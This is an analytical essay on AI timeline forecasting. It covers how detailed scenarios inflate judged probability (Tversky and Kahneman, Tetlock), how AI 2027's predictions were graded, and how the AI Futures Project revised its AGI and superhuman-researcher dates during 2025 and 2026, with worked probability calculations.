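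## Writing scenarios without mistaking detail for evidence

Telling a government that there is a 24% chance of a fast takeoff gives it little idea of what to prepare for. Forecasters therefore also write scenarios, which people find easier to discuss than probabilities. But a story tends to seem more likely as its author adds detail, even though each new detail is another thing that could be wrong.

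### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The table shows the average answers (geometric means), along with two similar comparisons from the same 1983 paper.

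| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns over 1,000 North Americans | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The right-hand column should never be higher. Every future with both an invasion and a diplomatic break includes a diplomatic break, so the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy.

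Each person saw only one version, so nobody in Istanbul contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded people of a danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. But people make the same mistake when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the question instead asked about the age of a second man, also picked at random, only 29% of a new group made the mistake.

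The students had no reason to think one man was older than the other, so the link between age and heart attacks must have caused the difference. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. A diplomatic break would be fairly likely after an invasion, and that thought raises people's estimate for the whole story.

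According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make such errors disappear. Asking for percentages doesn't seem to be enough. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Yet 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure. Someone writing a scenario could instead imagine 1,000 possible versions of 2040, count those with the outcome, and then count how many of those also have the cause, a number that can't be higher than the first count.

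### Lists that add up to 158%

Lists of possibilities can mislead people as well. Tversky and Koehler's theory, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* over its alternative *A* is

*s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)),

where *s* is the support for each description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

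People might take such a list as a hint from the researcher. To check, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake their own telephone number for a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Suppose a forecaster has three units of support for AGI by 2040 and three for no AGI by then, so each seems 50% likely. The forecaster then describes "no AGI" as "a financial crash, a chip shortage, an international ban, a missing idea or some other obstacle". This raises its support to five and its judged probability to 5/8, or about 63%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Listing several ways to build AGI would have raised the judged probability of AGI instead, also without any new information.

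Imagining scenarios can make forecasts less accurate, although consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Their theory is that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of any one of them. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* summarizes an experiment in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine ways that Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts' forecasts became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

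The worst affected were the "foxes" who specialized in the subject. Tetlock uses that name for open-minded thinkers and calls people who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but here the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities. So knowledge and an open mind offer little protection against this mistake, and may make it worse, since an expert can easily think of reasons why almost anything might happen.

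Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins with a 70% chance that Canada stays whole, 20% that only Quebec leaves and 10% that the country falls apart. After some vivid stories, these become 70%, 48% and 40%, which add up to 158%. Dividing by 1.58 gives 44%, 30% and 25%. The expert's estimate of the chance that Canada falls apart has more than doubled without any new evidence.

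### Why slow scenarios suffer most

The mixture of hazard rates used earlier gave a 41% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2039. Suppose someone writes a story about that slow world with twelve details, such as who governs, which companies lead and what machines can do. If each detail independently has an 80% chance of being right in a slow world, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Multiplying by the 41% chance of a slow world gives about a 3% chance that the whole story is right.

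| Details in the story | All correct if each is 80% likely | All correct if each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 8% |

A story that runs to 2039 usually needs more guesses about politics, companies and inventions than one that ends in 2028. For example, it has to cover three American presidential elections. The later guesses are also harder, so many of them are less than 80% likely to be right.

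A slow scenario also has to assume limits on what AI can do, and AI may exceed some of those limits without becoming AGI. AI's progress in mathematics has already exceeded what LEAP's slow scenario allows for 2030.

This doesn't make slow progress itself unlikely. The 41% covers a huge number of futures, with different presidents, companies and inventions. Each detailed story describes only a few of them, so even the most plausible slow story may have only a 3% chance of happening.

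Comparing stories can therefore be very misleading about how much more likely one kind of future is than another. Suppose a fast story has AGI arriving by 2039 and adds only four details, each 80% likely given that arrival. Its probability is 0.59 × 0.8⁴, or 24%, which is more than eight times that of the slow story. But AGI by 2039 is only about 1.4 times as likely as no AGI by then. A reader who compares how believable the two stories sound will conclude that slow progress is far less likely than it is.

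Fast scenarios avoid this problem only if they contain few details, and most are detailed. They cover fewer years but tend to include many more events per year. With twelve details, the chance of the fast story falls to about 4%.

### Details that depend on each other

Real details are rarely independent, and this can change the answer a lot. Suppose the person who wrote the slow story has a theory of how politics and business work, and thinks it has an even chance of being right. Each of the twelve details has a 95% chance of being true if the theory is right and a 65% chance if it is wrong. Each detail on its own is still 80% likely, but the chance that all twelve are true is now 0.5 × 0.95¹² + 0.5 × 0.65¹², or 27%, and the chance of the whole story rises from 3% to about 11%.

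A story can't be more likely than its least likely detail, however closely the details depend on each other. One detail can also make another less likely. For example, if the American government banned large training runs, American companies would be less likely to extend their lead over China, so a story in which both happen is less likely than the product of their separate probabilities.

Marcus ignored such links when he criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all AI research within about two and a half years. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he supposed that the story needed eight conditions, each with a 5% probability, and treated them as independent for simplicity. Multiplying the probabilities gave about four chances in 100 billion.

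The conditions Marcus had in mind are steps in one process, so success at an early step should make the later ones much more likely. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the total is 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%. That is still small, but it is about 100 million times larger than his figure. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each detail given that everything earlier in the story has happened.

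### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It grew out of a workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. Some participants described a day in someone's life in 2035, but Kokotajlo started from the present and worked forward year by year. He guessed in a jasmi.news interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the article took him about two months of half-time work.

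Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the scenario reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looked at which parts came true.

| Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, write notes to themselves as they reason, and then become agents | A great surge of AI propaganda |
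| AI earns enough to pay for training runs that cost over $100 million | The internet splits into separate ideological versions, such as a Christian one |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Censorship and personal feeds sort people into bubbles |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies control what they say | AI persuasion changes people's political views |

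Almost everything on the left is about technology, and everything on the right is about politics and culture. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast AI's abilities by extending trend lines, but have no such lines for politics. One exception is Kokotajlo's prediction that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, which was a political decision.

One successful scenario is weak evidence that people can write accurate ones, since we remember it partly because it succeeded. Kokotajlo thinks that dozens of people could have done as well, and that few tried because they were busy with other jobs. That makes luck a less likely explanation, since there were few scenarios to pick a winner from. It also suggests that his success came mostly from following the field closely, which he could have done without writing a story.

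### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took far more work. By Kokotajlo's account, about five people worked on it full time for more than half a year. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

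In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that increasingly take over its research, while China tries to catch up. In one of the two endings, the companies keep racing and people lose control of AI, and in the other, the companies slow down.

The authors called the scenario their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. But Kokotajlo has also said that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small." Both statements can be true, because a best guess only has to be more likely than any other single scenario. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note about this to prevent misunderstandings.

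MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls that scenario unrealistically smooth. Real history will contain strange events, and those can slow AI progress more than they can speed it up. But adding any particular strange event would have made the scenario less likely, since that event probably won't happen.

The most likely sequence of events can still be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, which has a 0.6% chance. But six heads and four tails, in any order, has a 25% chance. A scenario in which every step goes as expected is like the ten heads, so the events of *AI 2027* will probably happen later than in the story, if they happen at all.

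Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write AI 2027, checked its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
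| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| AI agents sold as personal assistants, but not widely used, in mid-2025 | Right |
| Chinese government centralizes AI companies and computing power by mid-2026 | Wrong |

Nardo reported the last result in December, noting that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

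The 65% depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. AI's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in their original model but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error. Their grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because they later decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had thought. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said this had arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

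At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the story places two years after publication would take about three years and one month. At 75%, it would take two years and eight months. But some events, such as elections, would still happen on schedule. In *AI 2027*, an AI better than any human AI researcher appears in September 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would appear around the end of 2028, after the next presidential election. So even if the story were right about everything technical except the speed, different people might be making the political decisions.

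Outside forecasters found it hard to grade the political parts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, lists many similarities between the story and real events. As in the story, the leading model became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to program. Anthropic also restricted its Mythos model to about 40 organizations, much as the story's OpenBrain keeps a model to itself.

Another of its comparisons is much looser. In the story, people who sympathize with AI safety are sidelined or fired in 2027. In February 2026, the American defense secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's demands, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. But the story's targets are individual employees, and OpenBrain has a close relationship with the government. Someone who accepts similarities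 this loose could find them in almost any story about AI and politics.

FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right or how close they came, but says the similarities make the later parts of the story more likely. That is reasonable for later events with the same causes as the ones that matched. Mythos's hacking ability is evidence for more dangerous hacking later, but it is weak evidence about what China's government will do. FutureSearch found that China's major role in the story has been noticeably absent from real events so far.

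### Are scenarios just fiction?

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that it persuades mainly through its writing. He wrote that when the story depends on a technical advance, it gives little detail about how the advance works and moves on to what the president thinks of it. He also objected that the authors gave no probabilities for other scenarios, and that a delay in any step would delay every later step.

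His criticism of the story's form is mostly right. But he also concluded that the story almost certainly underestimated the time left to prepare for AGI "by years if not decades", and the evidence since then makes decades look unlikely. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a friendlier critique, considered this plausible but too fast. By the earlier calculation, even the low end of METR's October range for Anthropic implied about 60% faster algorithmic progress. The prediction may have been only a few months early.

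Kokotajlo answers the charge of writing fiction by saying that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, while he and his coauthors were trying to guess what would happen. That aim doesn't make a story accurate, but he also says that writing one year at a time made him notice things he would otherwise have missed. In one of the tabletop exercises, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. American and Chinese leaders could then check each other's promises, which made a treaty possible. The president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

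*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that writing a scenario also exposes weak plans. While working on *AI 2040*, the group wanted the United States and China to pause AI development at a certain point in the story. They realized that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added an urgent program to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their real policy priorities to match. Someone who had only written "the two countries should agree to pause" could easily have missed this problem.

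The same article describes several drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario doesn't show which details its author is confident about, or which ones the argument depends on. Writing one can make people more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped. It can also make them overestimate the chance of a future because they have pictured it so often.

These benefits and drawbacks come from different uses of a scenario. Thinking of the lie detectors was useful even if nobody ever builds one, because it showed that a single invention could suddenly make a treaty possible. The same story becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence that the treaty, or the coup, is likely. Tversky and Kahneman made nearly the same distinction in 1983. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the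 main way to estimate its probability.

Kokotajlo hopes that more scenarios will reduce false confidence by showing readers a tree of possible futures instead of one path. His group ran a contest for alternative scenarios, but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Tetlock's experiment suggests that reading many scenarios, even good ones, could make all of them seem more likely. Additional scenarios would help much more if someone gave them probabilities that had to add up to 100%.

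A writer can also tell readers how unlikely a story is. *Slopworld 2035* describes a slow future in which companies replace skilled workers with mediocre AI. In one episode, the new owners of an architecture firm replace 99% of its architects with a chatbot. The author based the story on current trends but calls it very unlikely.

### From a probability to a short story

Suppose a college is deciding whether to expand its accounting course and wants to know what slow progress would mean for its graduates in 2039. It should estimate the probability of slow progress before anyone writes a story that could influence the estimate. The college uses the 41% chance of no AGI by the end of 2039 as its estimate.

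It then divides that future, and the alternative, into branches. The numbers here are invented.

| Situation at the end of 2039 | Probability |
|---|---|
| No AGI, mainly because researchers lack an important idea | 22% |
| No AGI, mainly because money, chips or electricity ran short | 8% |
| No AGI, mainly because governments stopped it | 6% |
| No AGI for some other reason | 5% |
| AGI has arrived | 59% |

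The branches must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. If the college raises one probability, it has to lower another and give a reason, which prevents the inflation that Tetlock saw. If the college finds that it had overlooked something, as the forecasters in Istanbul may have overlooked Poland, it should raise the total probability of slow progress, not just the probability of one slow scenario.

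Many published sets of scenarios don't work this way because they have another purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which allow 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. It left out some combinations with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government, contains five stories for testing policies, and the future could include parts of several. It would be a mistake to treat either set as a list of equally likely futures.

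*AI 2040* needs even more care. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors recommend. The college could use it to think about a pause, but not to estimate the chance of one.

Next, the college writes a story for the branch in which an idea is missing, and marks the details that its decision depends on. The draft has twelve, including these six:

| Detail in the draft | Does the decision depend on it? |
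|---|---|
| AI still makes expensive mistakes with unusual accounts | Yes |
| The law still requires a person to sign company accounts | Yes |
| Small businesses still pay accountants for advice | Yes |
| The Democrats win the 2036 presidential election | No |
| A Chinese company sells the most popular AI assistant | No |
| Robots load dishwashers in most homes | No |

Finally, the college gives the draft to a critic who didn't help write it. The critic removes any detail that wouldn't change the college's decision if it were false, even if the detail is plausible. For example, robots may well load dishwashers in 2039, but that has nothing to do with the demand for accountants. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* looks for implausible details instead. The critic should also question the details that remain, since authors tend to think their favorite details are essential.

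Suppose only the first three details remain after the critic's cuts. If each is 80% likely within this branch and they are independent, the story has a probability of 0.22 × 0.8³, or about 11%, compared with 1.5% when it had all twelve details. The shorter story is more probable because it fits many more possible futures, though the cuts don't make any of those futures more likely.

Graduates could also find work in futures the story leaves out, so the college should not treat 11% as their chance of finding work. If the college expects enough accounting jobs in 60% of slow futures and 20% of futures with AGI, the overall chance of enough jobs is 0.41 × 0.6 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 36%. The college should base its decision on that figure, though the story helps it see what those jobs depend on.

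## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

A forecaster who gives a 41% chance of no AGI by the end of 2039 will have to change that number as new results come in. The hard part is deciding how far to move it and whether to also change the model behind it.

### The rule on expected revisions

Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 50% next month already has a reason to go above 30%. A coherent forecaster can expect to change their mind, but their probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

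Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress has sped up, and a benchmark result is due next week. A high score is three times as likely if progress has sped up (60%) as it is if progress hasn't (20%).

| | Progress has sped up | It hasn't | Total | New belief in a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 18% | 14% | 32% | 56% |
| Low score | 12% | 56% | 68% | 18% |

The forecaster will go up to 56% or down to 18%, and the weighted average of the two is still 30%.

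Odds make it easier to combine several observations. A 30% belief that progress has sped up means odds of 3 to 7. A high score triples them to 9 to 7, or 56%, and another high score on an independent benchmark triples them again to 27 to 7, or 79%. The scores are independent if knowing one would not help predict the other for someone who already knew whether progress had sped up. If both benchmarks test the same programming skills, the second score adds less, and if it only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 56%.

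Someone who moves only halfway after the first high score will stop at 43%. They have already seen the evidence for the other 13 points, so they can expect to rise further without learning anything new. A forecaster who often does this will tend to revise in the same direction several times in a row. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row giving earlier dates would be only 3%.

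But a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that a forecaster is updating too slowly, because the rule limits the average revision, not the number of revisions in each direction. Suppose AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, which gives about a 50% chance within twenty years. After a year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline falls to 48%. If AGI arrives during that year, the chance rises to 100%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still about 50%, but the forecaster has a 97% chance of revising downward in the first year and a 71% chance of doing so ten years in a row.

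AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past forecasts by two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In 2021, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060, and Lifland generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased toward early dates. The median then fell to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. Extrapolating from these five revisions would have given the wrong direction for the next one, because Lifland moved the median later, to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Lifland's dates then moved earlier three times in 2026.

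That makes ten revisions with only two changes of direction. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each revision, the chance of so few changes would have been about 9%. This is mild evidence that Lifland updated slowly, but there are other explanations. For example, both of the later dates in 2025 came largely from work on the group's model, which took months to finish.

### Later dates in 2025

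Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the group started writing *AI 2027*. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten, they left the story in 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". The article suggests reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario.

In August, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) explains that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Instead, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Progress was about 50% faster than before, but this was still evidence for a later date to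 anyone who had expected a much larger jump.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) caused a larger shift. The model extends the trend in time horizons until AI can do all of a company's coding. This step accounts for limits on chips and staff, and for AI's help with research. The model then estimates how long AI needs to become a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which requires matching the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Finally, it simulates how quickly AI improves after that point without human researchers.

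With Lifland's median settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | About 1 year later |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | About 1 year later |

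The group attributes only 0.6 of those five years to time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes in the old model. In that model, if AI doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the early years.

Lifland had guarded against such mistakes by using a personal median of 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. This was sensible, but it is hard to know how much to allow for undiscovered errors.

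Several newspapers made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the most likely year given in April 2025 with a median from the new model. Some also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030.

In December, Kokotajlo also listed what would change his mind. He would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Continued fast growth in time horizons would also move his date earlier, since he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. He also wanted good measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, and might rebuild the model around them.

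But he broke the rule on expected revisions in the same post. He had private information that pointed to an earlier date and planned to return to it in a few months. "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines," he wrote. He should have moved his date a little earlier right away, even if he didn't have time to work out the full effect.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April, the dates did become earlier. The next table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for AI that takes over a company's coding.

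| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, and three new models had continued the fast trend. The forecasters had used a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo reduced it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

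Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The revision was a judgment, which nobody could check in the way they could check a doubling time.

The group also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting early automation. If nobody at the companies had expected automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. Some of them do expect it, which must count slightly in its favor under the rule on expected revisions.

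The August update added two methods, one based on revenue and the other, which the AI Futures Project prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the remainder doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction for one unusually good model, the date would be November 2027.

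In the full model, revenue, time horizons and coding speed-ups all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the methods aren't very independent, because they all feed the same model of AI progress and the same people chose the settings for each. The group admits that it may have been biased toward settings that confirmed its views, and Lifland chose some settings after looking at the results of the simple speed-up calculation.

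The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were still wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The group also changed the question in August. Its members had not agreed whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and they decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Part of the difference between the April and August dates could therefore come from this new condition.

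### November's surprise

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues responded with a new forecast. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his colleagues did. Now all of them thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

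凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the group's reconstruction of the trend in *AI 2027* does not reach the 1.7-fold speed-up the group inferred from METR's report until about April 2027. Real-world progress therefore seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario, after trailing it all year. The group's August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%.

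The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Median or estimate for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising effect of each benchmark gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
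| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method, conditioning, gives such an early date because in most of the simulations it keeps, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026 and sped up its own improvement from there.

But METR measured the pace of progress, and the model's estimate of research taste is derived from that pace. If something else caused the acceleration, such as more computing power for experiments, conditioning on it would raise the estimate of an ability AI may not have, which would in turn lead to a forecast of even faster progress. Some separate evidence on research taste came in August, when Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

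Requiring the runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November made the forecast later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than the rate implied by those two values.

### When a surprise should count against the model

Even if the model is perfect, someone who uses it to track 25 quantities should expect about one result that had only a 4% chance. One such result therefore isn't enough to reject the model. A surprise counts against the model when another believable explanation made the same result much more likely. The next table compares three explanations, using invented numbers.

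| Explanation | Weight before | Chance of an estimate of 1.7 or more | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right, and an unlikely run is coming true | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| The model leaves out something that sped up progress | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| The estimate is unreliable | 10% | 30% | 28% |

Conditioning alone uses only the case in the first row, although this forecaster should now give that case a weight of 26%. Suppose SAR has an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 in the first case, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. The overall chance is then 51%. If the missing cause is temporary and the forecaster lowers the 50% figure to 30%, the overall chance falls to 41%.

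The model's failure is a reason to widen the forecast, but not to return to the August dates. The simple extrapolations don't depend on the full model and still give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But they aren't independent of each other, and most rely heavily on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. Until they find the cause, it seems wrong to give February 2027 much more weight than the later dates.

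Assuming that nobody slows development also changes the forecast. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 42%. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the assumption leaves out what AI forecasters are least able to predict.

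### Overdue or overdone?

Many others also moved their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

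Mowshowitz also thought that many of these changes were "people fixing their failure to update previously". OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid progress for months, so METR's findings should not have been a great shock. The August forecast gives this view some support, because Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, although Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of four times in April. He had good reasons to discount their answers. METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, and in its February study it had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. But METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

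Some people thought the November forecast went much too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later came to doubt them. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out that this had happened. One model suggests that if that computing power had been growing at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI.

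Tadepalli also doubts the huge speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

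This survey is useful because it asks people what they would pay for AI rather than how fast they feel. But it compares the newest AI with a model from December 2025, which leaves out any help AI was already giving by then, so Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Multiplying the effects of AI and extra experiments gives about 1.4, well short of METR's main estimate of 1.9. However, 1.4 matches the figure METR gets when it includes models from all developers, so part of the acceleration may be measurement error.

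Google DeepMind's recent return to the top of public benchmarks is further evidence for Tadepalli's view. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, a rival with weaker ones would probably not have caught up. Tadepalli admits that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may still be large.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On September 1, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave a time horizon of about 27 hours at 80% success. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

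One objection is that some tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, AI would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon could be far too short. Impossible tasks don't explain the slow growth as easily, unless staff kept giving AI harder tasks. But neither company is Anthropic, whose data METR studied, and Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

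The doubts are strongest about what comes after SAR. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns only AI research. An AI that replaces every AI researcher might still need data from hospitals, courts and factories before it could match experts there, and METR's findings at Anthropic don't show how long that would take. A forecaster could reasonably move the date of SAR a long way because of the report and hardly change their estimate of the time from SAR to AI that matches experts in every field.

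### A routine for revisions

A forecaster should choose indicators before the results come out, and write down how likely each result is if the forecast is right and if it is wrong. Suppose someone gives SAR a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and plans to check two indicators on July 1, 2027. The probabilities here are invented.

| Result by July 1, 2027 | Chance if SAR arrives by the end of 2028 | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
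|---|---|---|---|---|
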